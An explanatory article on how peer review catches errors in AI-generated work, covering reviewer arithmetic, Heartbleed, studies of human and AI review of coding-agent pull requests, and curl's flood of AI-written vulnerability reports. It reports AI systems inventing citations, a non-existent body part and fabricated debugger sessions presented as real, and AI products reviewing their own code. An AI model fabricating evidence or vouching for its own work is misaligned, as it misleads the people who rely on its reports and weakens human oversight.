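# Professional peer communities as a check on AI-generated work

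## How peers check one another's work, and when extra reviewers help

A professional peer community is a group of people in one trade who can see, question and correct one another's work. Programmers read each other's code before it enters a shared project, volunteer editors go over new Wikipedia articles, physicians give second opinions, and teachers comment on each other's lesson plans. These practices developed for work that people wrote themselves, but a growing share of the work is now AI-generated, meaning that an AI system drafted all or most of the text, code or teaching material and a person or a software agent then submitted it. Whoever asked for the draft is its first reader, and often the only one before it goes out. Peers may catch errors that this first reader misses, but adding more peers helps only under certain conditions.

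In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a 237-page review, by the consultancy Deloitte Australia, of the computer systems that automate welfare penalties. The review cited a book that Lisa Burton Crawford, a professor of public and constitutional law at Sydney University, had never written. Neither Deloitte nor the department, which was paying 440,000 Australian dollars for the review, caught the false reference. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the same university, noticed it when he read the report. He told the Associated Press (2025) that the book had to be an AI's invention or "the world's best kept secret", and he found up to 20 errors in all, including a made-up quotation from a federal judgment. *Deloitte returns thousands of dollars to the Australian government* (Graell, 2025) reports that Rudge also knocked on colleagues'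 doors to ask whether they had written the works attributed to them. Deloitte did not answer when the Associated Press asked whether AI had produced the errors, but the corrected version disclosed the use of a generative AI system, and the firm agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee.

Rudge's advantage was needing little extra time or skill to find out whether the work was right, as opposed to whether it looked right. A consultant would have had to search library catalogues for each title, while Rudge only had to glance at the titles and walk down the corridor.

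This correction came after publication, and communities differ in whether they check before or after. The Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit organisation that hosts open-source software projects, uses the term "review-then-commit" for a policy under which every change needs approval before it enters the code. Under "commit-then-review", developers make changes freely and colleagues can strike them out later; the foundation's *ASF Glossary* acknowledges that this may let more bugs through. In many projects today, review-then-commit takes the form of a pull request, a proposed change that others can review before a maintainer, someone with authority over the project, merges or rejects it. Checking first protects users but makes sound work wait for a reviewer. Checking afterwards opens the work to people nobody would have thought to ask, as happened with Rudge, but any error is in use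 until someone catches it.

Communities also differ in what it takes to block a proposal. The Apache Software Foundation normally requires three votes in favour of a code change and none against. A single qualified voter can veto the change by giving a technical reason, and the others cannot overrule the veto. Releases of finished packages are decided by majority vote, and nobody can veto them. Under a looser procedure called "lazy consensus", a developer announces a plan and goes ahead unless somebody objects within a set period, such as three days. Its weakness is that silence doesn't show whether anyone read the plan. The foundation does not allow lazy consensus for code changes that must be reviewed before they are committed.

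### The arithmetic of a shared check

The catch rate of a reviewer, or of a group, is the share of real errors that the reviewer or group flags. A simple model shows how the group's rate depends on its members. Suppose an error is detectable, in the sense that a competent reviewer has some chance of seeing it. Each reviewer actually looks at the faulty passage with probability a and, when looking, spots the error with probability p. One reviewer then catches it with probability ap and misses it with probability 1 − ap. If n reviewers work independently, all of them miss it with probability (1 − ap)^n. Where one flag is enough, the group's catch rate is therefore

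1 − (1 − ap)^n.

In the table, p = 0.4, meaning that a reviewer spots four in ten detectable errors. It gives the result for one reviewer and for two groups of five, then repeats it assuming that 30% of all errors are invisible to everyone, which multiplies each figure by 0.7. The last column uses a different rule, that more than half of the reviewers must flag the error.

| Reviewers | Detectable errors caught, one flag enough | All errors caught, if 30% are invisible | Detectable errors caught, majority needed |
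|---|---|---|---|
| One, always looking | 40% | 28% | 40% |
| Five, always looking | 92% | 65% | 32% |
| Five, each looking one time in five | 34% | 24% | 0.5% |

Five attentive reviewers catch far more errors than one does. If each of the five looks only one time in five, they catch slightly fewer than one attentive reviewer, although the average is still one look per error. In about a third of cases (0.8^5) none of the five looks, and in others two or three duplicate each other's effort by checking the same passage. If attention falls in exact proportion to the size of the group, adding more people lowers the catch rate further, towards 33%. It would take about 31 reviewers who look one time in five to match five who always do.

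Even when all the reviewers are attentive, each extra one adds less than the one before. The second adds 24 percentage points to the catch rate, and the fifth adds about 5. Because some errors are invisible to every reviewer, adding more reviewers can't raise the catch rate above a limit, which is 70% in this example.

The formula also overstates how many errors a group catches, because it gives every detectable error the same p, when some are harder to spot than others. Suppose half the errors are easy and half are hard, and a reviewer who looks catches 70% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. The average reviewer still catches 40% overall. But five such reviewers together catch nearly all the easy errors and only 41% of the hard ones, or about 70% overall, instead of the 92% the formula predicts. Statisticians would say these reviewers have correlated errors, meaning they tend to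 miss the same things, which limits what each extra reviewer adds.

False alarms, meaning sound work that a reviewer flags as faulty, accumulate by the same arithmetic. If each of five reviewers wrongly flags 5% of sound items, the group flags 1 − 0.95^5, or 23%. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 submissions, 50 of them with detectable faults, one attentive reviewer would catch 20 of the faulty ones and raise about 48 false alarms. Five would catch 46 and raise about 215. Somebody has to check those 215, and that time should be counted too. Apache's rule that a veto must include a technical reason is an easy way to reduce this burden, since the objector does part of the work.

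If the same five reviewers decided by majority, they would wrongly stop only about one sound item in a thousand. But they would also let through two-thirds of the detectable errors, more than a single reviewer would miss, because most errors in this example are ones that most reviewers miss. Majority votes suit other kinds of questions, but when the aim is to find faults, one informed objection should normally be enough to stop the work for another look.

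### When a majority is wiser than its members

A 1785 theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, concerns a group that chooses by majority between two answers, one of them correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the theorem's two assumptions. Each member must have the same probability of being right, which must exceed one half, and the members' chances of being right must be statistically independent. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. For example, five independent judges who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 84% of the time. If each member's probability of being right is below one half, a larger group is more likely to be wrong.

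Asking several physicians separately for a diagnosis comes fairly close to this setting, but searching a long document for an unknown error does not, as the reviewers in the table show. They correctly judge 95% of sound items but only 40% of faulty ones. If one item in ten is faulty, they are right nearly 90% of the time overall. But review can only do good on the faulty items, and there a majority vote is less accurate than a single reviewer, because each reviewer is right less than half the time.

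Independence is the more fragile of the two assumptions. A secret ballot makes judgments independent in the everyday sense, because people can't see one another's assessments and so one reviewer's mistake does not cause the next. This does not guarantee the statistical independence that Condorcet's theorem needs because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people who never speak to each other can still share evidence, concepts and methods. If a witness lies well, each juror who believes the lie is wrong for the same reason. Reviewers of an AI-generated draft all read the same fluent text, and were often trained in the same trade to trust the same signs of quality. AI models that act as reviewers can also share blind spots, and researchers have begun to measure the extent of this overlap.

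### Enough eyeballs

The best-known argument for having many reviewers comes from programming. In the 1990s, the programmer Eric Raymond tried to explain why Linux, an operating system that Linus Torvalds was developing in public with volunteers, worked so well. Torvalds treated users as fellow developers and constantly released new versions, sometimes more than one a day. Raymond argued in *Release Early, Release Often* that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," a line that became famous. He meant that with enough testers and co-developers, almost every problem is found quickly and the fix is obvious to someone.

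Raymond argued that extra testers help because each one uses the program differently and brings slightly different skills, which raises the chance that a bug is shallow to somebody, even though the deepest bug gets no simpler. He also noted that contributors select themselves. They care enough about the software to use it, learn how it works and attempt a repair, so both a and p in the formula are high for them. Raymond also recorded Torvalds's correction that one person usually finds a problem and another understands it, and that finding it is the bigger challenge.

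There is some evidence that a variety of reviewers helps. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) analysed 35 public bug bounty programmes, in which organisations pay outside security researchers for the flaws they report. A researcher's chance of finding another bug in the same programme fell steeply with each one found, whereas programmes with twice as many researchers received slightly more than twice as many valid reports. Adding new people therefore helped more than having the same people search for longer. The figure for reports needs some caution, because programmes with many bugs also attract many researchers. The researchers were also paid, so the study offers little evidence about unpaid review.

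*Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017), a programming textbook, describes how its author posted code to colleagues and, before devising any tests, received a reply listing several bugs, then a second listing more bugs in the repaired version. The author took this as confirmation of Raymond's claim, but then asked how many of those "eyeballs" will actually look at a given piece of code (a), and how many belong to people able to find the bug (p). The author thought these reviewers would probably have missed some of the bugs if they had not had experience with distributed file systems.

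The standard counterexample is Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the free software library that a large part of the internet used to encrypt its traffic. The flaw was in a feature called Heartbeat, which lets one computer test whether another is still connected by sending a short message, stating its length and asking for the message back. The code never compared the stated length with the real one. An attacker could therefore send one word, claim that it was thousands of characters long, and receive whatever was next to it in the other machine's memory, possibly including passwords and encryption keys. Robin Seggelmann, a German volunteer, submitted the code on New Year's Eve 2011, according to Digital Trends, and it was released publicly in March 2012. Anyone could have read the faulty code for two years before Google's security team and the firm Codenomicon found the flaw in the spring of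 2014.

The Register (2014) estimated that perhaps only two people studied the code before the rest of the world adopted it: Seggelmann and Stephen Henson, the core developer who reviewed it and also missed the error. Digital Trends counted 11 people on the OpenSSL team. Most were volunteers, and all but Henson had another full-time job. In an essay carried by Zeus News, Steve Marquess, who handled the project's money, put its income from donations at about 2,000 US dollars a year. A Google security engineer told HuffPost that a formal audit would have cost at least 100,000 dollars. The project was short of developers as well as money. Marquess was holding roughly 100,000 dollars' worth of signed consulting contracts that no qualified developer had time to work on.

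In *The Human Side of Heartbleed*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier leaned toward blaming a lack of review. He wrote that the mistake should have been obvious and that thousands of large companies used the code without reviewing it after its release. Marquess objected that plenty of security researchers had examined OpenSSL closely, and that any of them would have been proud to find the bug. Both accounts can be true, because the bug occupied about ten lines among hundreds of thousands, and an expert can study a library for months without reading those lines with the right question in mind. What counts is the attention each passage gets, which can be close to zero even in a project that thousands of people know well.

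Heartbleed also fell outside the mechanism Raymond had described, in which most of the people who found bugs were users whose program had failed. Heartbleed caused no visible failure in ordinary use, so the millions of people who relied on OpenSSL every day had no reason to notice it. Similarly, an invented book in a footnote causes no visible failure, and only a reader who checks the citation will discover that the book doesn't exist.

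In January 2026 the OpenSSL project announced twelve vulnerabilities in the same library that its maintainers had not known about, all found by an AI system from the company AISLE. Three dated from 1998 to 2000. Schneier (2026), in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, quotes with approval AISLE's claim that they had outlasted two decades of expert audits and millions of hours of automated testing. A new kind of reviewer thus found errors that were in effect invisible to earlier reviewers, and that adding more reviewers of the earlier kind had not exposed.

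### Why people look less than they could

Two well-known tendencies lower a. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Social loafing is the tendency to put in less effort when others share responsibility for the result. The five reviewers who each look one time in five illustrate social loafing strong enough to cancel the whole benefit of extra reviewers. Experiments are needed to measure how strong the effect is in practice.

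Automation bias can grow when software is usually right. In The Verge's *Google’s healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025), Maulin Shah, chief medical information officer of the American hospital group Providence, described how this happens. Software that expands a doctor's shorthand into plain instructions gets it right so often that the doctor stops reading the expanded version, and then misses the one occasion when it is wrong. The article mainly concerns a 2024 research paper in which Google presented Med-Gemini, its family of medical AI models. One example showed the system diagnosing an old stroke in the "basilar ganglia", a structure that does not exist. The phrase combines the basal ganglia, which help to control movement, and the basilar artery. The paper had more than 50 authors, and medical professionals reviewed it before publication, but having that many authors did not mean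 that 50 people had checked that line. Bryan Moore, a neurologist with no part in the paper, caught the error. Google called it a misspelling, and anyone might overlook two wrong letters, whether a person or a machine had typed them.

*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) examined 100 fabricated citations in 53 papers that NeurIPS, a major AI conference, accepted in 2025. Three to five expert reviewers had read each paper. Some of the fabrications were hard to detect, such as those with a working link to a genuine but different paper, but one credited a work to "Firstname Lastname and Others". Any reviewer who read that line would almost certainly have noticed the problem, so the most likely explanation is that none of them read the reference list. Ansari similarly concludes that reviewers don't routinely check citations. The sample can't be used to estimate how often reviewers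 catch fabrications, because it includes only those that got through, and nobody knows how many the reviewers caught.

Fabricated citations are increasing at other conferences. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with at least one fabricated citation at three conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent meeting. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that fabricated references in the proceedings of SIGCSE TS, a conference on computing education, rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. This could happen even if reviewers are as careful as before, because more drafting with AI gives them more fabricated references to miss. Ansari proposes that conferences run every reference through an automated check at submission. A database search takes little effort and can catch references that match no real publication.

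## Review of AI-generated pull requests in open-source projects

Open-source programming leaves a better record of who checked what than most trades do. On GitHub, the largest host of such projects, a contributor opens a pull request from a personal account, or a program does so from a bot account. Automated tests usually run first. Other people can then comment on the change, and a reviewer can formally approve it or request changes. The contributor revises the code, sometimes over several rounds, until a maintainer merges the change or closes it unmerged.

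This process does not guarantee that a second person reads a change, because contributors with the necessary rights can merge their own changes unless the project's settings prevent it. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, found that among merged pull requests, the submitter had done the merging for 58% of those by human programmers and 78% of those by AI agents.

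AI coding agents now write and submit changes, and automated reviewers, now usually AI models, comment on changes alongside or in place of people. Some agents, including GitHub's Copilot and Cognition's Devin, open pull requests from their own bot accounts, while OpenAI's Codex generally works under the login of the developer who gave it the task. In the public record, a developer who comments on Copilot's work therefore looks like an outside reviewer, while one who does the same for Codex's work looks like the author.

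### How often a person takes part

Much of the evidence comes from AIDev, a public dataset of 932,791 pull requests by five coding agents. Researchers mostly use a subset of 33,596 pull requests with full comment and review histories, from projects with at least 100 GitHub stars. Codex produced 65% of this subset. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) use agent pull requests from AIDev that date from December 2024 to July 2025, so the findings describe much weaker agents than those of late 2026. Projects that ban AI-generated contributions are missing from the dataset.

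Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that 61% of 33,596 AI-generated pull requests had no recorded review. Of those with a recorded review, 59% had comments only from automated reviewers. A human visibly took part in reviewing 16% of all the pull requests.

Within the same projects, however, human programmers' pull requests get only slightly more attention than AI-generated ones. Duma and colleagues also examined projects that had both kinds, with 9,616 AI-generated pull requests and 5,574 human ones. The table shows shares of all pull requests of each kind, recalculated from their counts.

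| Review on record | AI-generated | Human |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 35% |
| Automated reviewers only | 41% | 35% |
| Humans and automated reviewers | 24% | 14% |
| Humans only | 6% | 17% |

A human took part in reviewing 30% of the AI-generated pull requests and 31% of the human ones (the sum of the last two rows). The low figure for the full set comes mainly from the other projects, which are mostly less popular. They account for about 24,000 AI-generated pull requests, of which 74% had no recorded review and only 10% had a human take part in the review.

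About 26% of human comments on AI-generated pull requests only gave an agent an instruction, such as to fix a failing test, compared with 2% on human-written ones. People who give such instructions may have read the code closely, but we can't tell from the instructions alone. Excluding these comments and messages to other automated tools, people left 0.43 comments per AI-generated pull request and 0.74 per human-written one. These counts still include remarks like "thanks" and "LGTM" ("looks good to me").

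Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot?*, report a much starker contrast. They added 174,567 human pull requests from the same projects and period, and divided the AI-generated ones by the type of account that opened them. Under 2% of the merged AI-generated pull requests from bot accounts had no human comment or review. For those from personal accounts, which Gao and colleagues treat as a sign that a human and an AI wrote the change together, 79% had no comment or review from another person, compared with 20% of merged pull requests written without AI.

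Newcomers' AI-assisted work got the least scrutiny. Gao and colleagues measured each contributor's share of a project's code just before the project received its first AI-assisted pull request. For newcomers, who had written none of the code, 87% of merged AI-assisted pull requests received no response from another person, compared with 61% for the top half of established contributors. Newcomers' AI-assisted changes took about four hours to merge on average, while changes that similar contributors made without AI took nearly four days. Without AI, newcomers received slightly more comments and reviews per merged pull request than established contributors did, although a larger share of their pull requests received none (23% compared with 15%).

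Many of these newcomers can't have been strangers to the project, though. Gao and colleagues counted about 24,000 merged agent pull requests, 13,600 of them from newcomers. The 78% self-merge rate that Yoshioka and colleagues found implies that someone other than the submitter merged only about 5,400 of the total. If both teams counted the same pull requests, as seems likely, newcomers must have merged at least 8,000 of their own, which requires rights that projects don't give to strangers. Some may have joined the team recently. Others may be established developers using a second username, since Gao and colleagues did not link accounts belonging to the same person. The finding is therefore weak evidence that maintainers accept code from unknown people with little scrutiny, and better evidence that developers who direct an agent often merge the result without anyone else reviewing it.

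### Why the counts disagree

Duma's and Gao's teams disagree most about human code. Duma and colleagues found that no human took part in reviewing 69% of human pull requests, whereas Gao and colleagues found that only 20% of merged human pull requests had no outside comment or review. The most likely explanation is silent approval, in which a human reviewer accepts a change without commenting. Duma and colleagues class every pull request without comments as unreviewed, while Gao and colleagues count formal reviews as well as comments, so they probably count an approval without any text.

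A third dataset, from open-source projects run by AI developers, supports this explanation. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that someone other than the author had formally reviewed about 80% of merged pull requests without detected AI use, which matches Gao's figure. But excluding a few very high-volume accounts, only 20% to 26% of merged pull requests had a human comment attached to a line of code, which is closer to Duma's figure. Reviewers thus typically approve human pull requests with little or no written explanation.

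The type of account matters more for AI-generated code. Duma and colleagues pooled all the agents, so their figure for human participation includes developers commenting on work they had requested from Copilot or Devin. Gao and colleagues put Copilot and Devin pull requests in a separate group. Their remaining group consists largely of Codex pull requests, where the person who requested the work counts as the author. The sample used by Gao and colleagues also includes less popular projects, where Duma and colleagues found little review of any kind.

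Neither team controlled for task difficulty. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers use agents for easy tasks, and some of these, such as correcting a typo in a manual, need no discussion. The teams also didn't count the defects that reviewers missed, so their figures can't be used to calculate a catch rate. The figures are relevant to *a*, the chance that a reviewer looks at all, but they don't show whether someone who approved without comment read every line or none.

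### Longer changes in AI research projects

The agent pull requests in AIDev end in mid-2025, before much of the growth in AI-generated code. Bodkin and colleagues compared the first quarter of 2024, when their methods detected no agent-written code, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. Their data covers 2,135 code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. By the last quarter, 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI use. The true share is higher, because many tools leave no trace. The median regular contributor was submitting nearly three times as much code as in early 2024.

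Human review remained common despite that growth. In June 2026, 79% of merged pull requests without detected AI use had a formal review by another person, about the same as in early 2024, compared with 71% of those with detected AI use. The gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of regular contributors instead of their number of pull requests, so projects that merge a lot of code with few people probably account for most of it.

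Comments became much sparser, however. On human-reviewed pull requests without detected AI use, reviewers left 4.0 comments per thousand changed lines in early 2024 and 1.8 in June 2026. The June 2026 figure for pull requests with AI use was 1.4. Most of the decline comes from longer pull requests, though Bodkin and colleagues read it as a sign of reduced attention. Going by their tables, the average reviewed change without detected AI use grew from about 370 lines to 600, while the number of comments on it fell from about 1.5 to 1.1. AI-assisted changes averaged about 770 lines and also drew 1.1 comments. The line counts include automatically generated files, which reviewers can sensibly skip, so attention to the important lines may have fallen less than the comment rate did.

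Human review fell most sharply for 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. Humans reviewed about half of these accounts' merged pull requests in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026. In projects that were active throughout, the June figure was still 44%, so much of the decline comes from newer or less active projects. The accounts' share of merged pull requests rose from about 5% in early 2024 to 15% in the second quarter of 2026. Bodkin and colleagues selected the accounts by volume alone and did not check how much of their code came from AI.

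### When the reviewer is also an AI

An automated reviewer can look at every change, however many arrive, so *a* is close to one. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) identified 2.8 million agent-written pull requests on GitHub and found AI reviews on 8.8% of them. The median first AI review arrived within five minutes. The number of pull requests both written and reviewed by AI rose from fewer than 100 in the first quarter of 2025 to roughly 80,000 in the third.

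In 84% of these cases, the product that wrote the code also reviewed it. For Copilot's pull requests, the share was 96%. A misunderstanding that leads a model to write a bug may also lead it to accept the bug on review, although a product may use different models for the two jobs. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb did not measure how many errors such reviews miss, and they could not see whether a human had also reviewed the pull requests.

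*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that 85% to 87% of reviews started by an AI agent got no follow-up from a person or an agent. When people reviewed AI-generated code, the exchanges were 11.8% longer than when they reviewed human-written code. The agents' own replies account for at least part of the extra length, though closer scrutiny might also contribute.

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) examines AIDev pull requests that received comments but no formal approval or request for changes. Maintainers merged 45% of the 281 with comments only from automated reviewers, compared with 68% of the 1,176 with comments only from humans. Chowdhury and colleagues also searched the automated comments on 98 abandoned pull requests for words that indicate a serious problem, such as a crash or a security flaw. On 60% of these pull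 requests, fewer than a third of the automated comments contained such words.

The researchers conclude that unhelpful comments contributed to the abandonment of pull requests. But they did not analyse the comments on merged pull requests, which might have been equally unhelpful. Maintainers may also have lost interest in some changes early, so that only software commented on them. The merge rate is also a poor measure of a reviewer, because a reviewer that exposed bad code would lower it.

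Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, come closer to measuring cause and effect. GitHub opened Copilot's review tool to the public in February 2025, and maintainers adopted it at different times. Xu and colleagues compared how workload changed for 689 maintainers who adopted the tool and 1,902 who never used it. After adoption, maintainers handled about 10% more pull requests, with 14% more review comments on each. Submissions by people jumped in the first month and later fell below the comparison group's, while submissions by bots kept growing.

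Pull requests written by people were merged slightly faster when Copilot had reviewed them, while those written by bots were merged more slowly. Most of the bots in this study follow fixed rules, for example to update a software library, so the result is weak evidence about AI coding agents. Maintainers also chose when to adopt the tool, and some may have done so because they expected a busy period. Still, the study shows no sign that the tool reduced maintainers' workload. Somebody has to read its comments and decide which are false alarms. Poor AI-written submissions can also overwhelm a project by other routes, such as bug reports, which the curl project stopped rewarding in January 2026 for this reason.

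### What happened to the code after merging

Tracking how often merged code has to be repaired is a better test of what reviewers missed. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues searched for pull requests that fixed an earlier one within 30 days. Each candidate had to be classified as a fix and change at least one of the same files as the earlier pull request. An AI model then judged whether it repaired that earlier change. A person checked a sample of the fixes the model had accepted and found that 90% were genuine.

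Such fixes followed 3.7% of agent pull requests and 2.3% of human ones merged over the same period. Within the same projects, the odds of such a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' work (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). In the wider sample, the agent that wrote the faulty code also submitted 70% of the repairs, although a person may have noticed the problem and asked for the fix.

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked individual lines of code in 182 projects between May 2025 and May 2026. Agent-written and human-written lines were changed at similar rates overall, but corrective changes affected agent-written lines at a 49% higher rate. Within 180 days of merging, bug fixes had altered 4.0% of agent-written lines and 2.7% of human-written lines. Reverts, in which a project undoes an earlier change, were too rare for a firm comparison,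 and the data are compatible with an agent rate anywhere from about half the human rate to three and a half times it.

Other researchers found no such disadvantage. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bug fixes back to the changes that introduced the faulty lines, and found slightly fewer of those changes in agent pull requests than in human ones. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found that fixes at one company did not disproportionately follow AI-assisted work when it controlled for how busy the developers were.

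Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers recognise a bug fix. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* looks for words such as "bug" and "crash" in the description of a change. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, tested keyword rules against 618 human labels. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the rules scored 0.38 and AI models about 0.7, roughly the level of agreement between two people. When they repeated Xia and Miller's analysis on different data, the result for corrective changes depended on the classification method. Xia and Miller had combined keyword rules with an AI model for unclear cases, and their labels agreed almost perfectly with those of an author who checked 100 changes by hand.

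AI-generated code merged in 2025 seems to have needed somewhat more repair than human code, judging by the studies that compare code within the same projects and check their labels most carefully. The absolute difference was small, since over 96% of the agents' pull requests had no verified fix within a month. However, some bugs take longer to surface, such as Heartbleed, which went unnoticed for two years.

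It is harder to tell whether more review would have prevented the repairs. Xia and Miller found that projects that merged more pull requests without review changed agent-written lines sooner relative to human-written ones, with the rate about 6% higher for each additional 10 percentage points of unreviewed pull requests. But this rate counts every later change, not only bug fixes, and the six project characteristics they tested explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

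Takerngsaksiri and colleagues examined individual pull requests and found that the direction of the association between review activity and later fixes depended on the comparison. Across all projects, agent pull requests that later needed a fix had received slightly less review. Within a single project, after adjusting for the number of files, a pull request with ten times as much review activity had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix. Reviewers probably comment most on difficult changes, which are also the most likely to contain bugs. A project could separate the effect of review from that of difficulty by randomly assigning similar pull requests to lighter or heavier review, but none of these researchers was in a position to do so.

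## curl and the cost of checking AI-written security reports

curl is a free program that transfers data over the internet, and its library, libcurl, lets other software do the same. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project almost thirty years ago and still leads it, puts the number of installations at about thirty billion, in phones, cars, televisions and game consoles. A serious flaw in it would affect nearly everyone, so the project has long invited strangers to look for one. In this case the AI-generated work is usually a claim that somebody else's code is faulty. When the claim is wrong it is a false alarm, and curl's maintainers have to find that out.

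From April 2019 the project paid for valid reports through a bug bounty. Researchers submitted them on HackerOne, a commercial bug bounty platform, and a separate fund, the Internet Bug Bounty, supplied the money. Rewards ranged from 500 US dollars for a minor flaw to 10,000 for a critical one, according to LWN. Before it closed, the programme paid over 100,000 dollars for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, and Stenberg considered the money well spent.

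*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how curl handles a security report. A security team of seven experienced maintainers reads it in private, and one of them usually replies within the hour. The team then decides whether it describes a vulnerability, an ordinary bug or neither, which takes from hours to several days. If the vulnerability is real, they agree on its severity with the reporter, write a patch and publish an advisory under a CVE number, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. Security teams all over the world then have to decide whether to update their own copies of curl.

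### Three or four readers for every report

By the middle of 2025, many of the reports curl received were "slop", low-quality AI output produced in bulk. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) estimated that slop made up about 20% of that year's submissions, and that only about 5% of submissions had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. The table combines figures from several of Stenberg's posts. The 2024 rate is calculated from a later remark that reports were arriving four to five times as fast as they had that year.

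| Period | Reports received | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | One or two a week | Over 15% (typical before 2025) |
| First half of 2025 | About two a week | About 5% |
| September 2025 | Three or four a week | Below 5% (2025 as a whole) |
| February 2026, after the bounty ended | Eight in the month | One of the eight |
| April 2026 | One every 20 hours | 15% to 16% |

Obvious slop can't explain the whole fall in 2025. If a fifth of the reports were worthless and the rest were as good as before, about 12% would still have been real. Stenberg suspected that AI had also misled many people who wrote their own reports or hid their use of it better. He also thought researchers might have already found the easy flaws in the bounty's first five years, though the recovery in 2026 shows that plenty of flaws remained for people with better tools.

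Three or four team members checked each report, and each spent between half an hour and three hours on it, for a total of 1.5 to 12 hours. When 5% of reports are real, the team spends 30 to 240 hours checking reports for each vulnerability it confirms, compared with 10 to 80 hours at the older rate of 15%, assuming that true and false reports take equally long. Stenberg works on curl full time, but some colleagues may have only three hours a week for it, and a single bad report could take up all of that time.

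In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), a talk in Stockholm, Stenberg examined a fabricated report that looked like the work of a careful researcher. It named a function as faulty, described a crash, and included a session in a debugger, a tool for pausing a running program and looking inside it. It also listed the contents of the processor's registers, which hold the values in use at that moment. The function did not exist, the crash did not happen, and the reporter or the reporter's AI had made up the debugger session and the register contents.

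Each of these details needs a different check. Searching the source code for the function takes seconds, but if the name is missing, the reporter may have misspelled it or be using another version. Someone then has to build curl, follow the reporter's steps and see whether it crashes. If it doesn't, the fault may still depend on a particular operating system or setting, so the team asks the reporter for more information and tries again. The register contents don't help, because the team has no crash to compare them with. Only someone who could recognise a real flaw of this kind can do these checks, whereas inventing the details takes one prompt.

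Many of the people who sent such reports seemed to believe they were helping. They were the first to read their AI tool's output, but could not tell that it was false. The curl team identified false reports and published a list of 21 in July 2025. Its review worked, at least on the fabrications the team recognised, but the problem was the effort it took.

In January 2026, seven submissions arrived within sixteen hours, and ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* put the total since New Year at 20. Stenberg announced that the bounty would end on 31 January, to remove the incentive to report invented flaws. The team also left HackerOne for GitHub's private reporting tool and promised to ban and publicly ridicule anyone who submitted slop. Stenberg rejected the popular suggestion of charging reporters an entrance fee, because international payments are a nuisance to manage and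 a fee would deter some people with real findings.

Money was probably part of the attraction, but it doesn't explain why curl suffered more than other projects. HackerOne's figures showed that reports to comparable open-source programmes that also paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, had stayed flat or fallen slightly over the previous year.

### The reports improve and the queue grows

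The change seemed to work at first. In his weekly report of 27 February 2026, Stenberg counted only eight submissions on GitHub that month. But the team had stopped paying rewards and moved reporting to GitHub at the same time, and either could have caused the drop. GitHub's tool lacked features the team wanted, such as a way to publish rejected reports, so curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March. The project still paid no rewards, but new reports came in immediately.

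These reports were much better. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that slop was no longer a problem, although almost every report now showed signs of AI use. The team was again confirming about 15% or 16% of reports. Ending the bounty may have driven away some people who sent in fabrications, but it is unlikely to be the main reason for the improvement. Maintainers of more than twenty other projects, including the Linux kernel and Firefox, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they were also getting more reports of decent quality. Better AI models are a more likely cause. By October, Stenberg noted in *ignore the slop* (2026) that AI tools often supplied a working demonstration of the flaw, which had been one of the hardest parts of a reporter's job.

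However, a good report takes the team longer than a bad one. Once the maintainers have confirmed the problem, they must still judge how serious it is, find out when it entered the code, fix it and write the advisory. Stenberg (2026) observed in April that very few reporters helped with the fix. Even experts find severity hard to judge. That same month, the team confirmed a seventh vulnerability for the next release and then withdrew it as "just a bug".

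By late May, curl was receiving more than one report per day, and Stenberg described spending almost every working day on them in a post reproduced with *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). The project then accepted no vulnerability reports during July, as Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). Afterwards, Stenberg called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers rested and resumed reviewing pull requests that had been waiting while security reports took all their attention. The risk was that anyone who found a serious flaw that month had no way to tell the project. By early August, Stenberg knew of no resulting attack but said it was too soon to be sure.

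For part of October, curl received about ten new reports a day, according to Stenberg's weekly report of 24 October 2026. At the 2025 estimate of 1.5 to 12 hours per report, a team of about seven would need to spend 15 to 120 hours a day reading them. Many of the reports were duplicates, because several researchers had run similar tools on the same code, but somebody still had to read each one to find that out.

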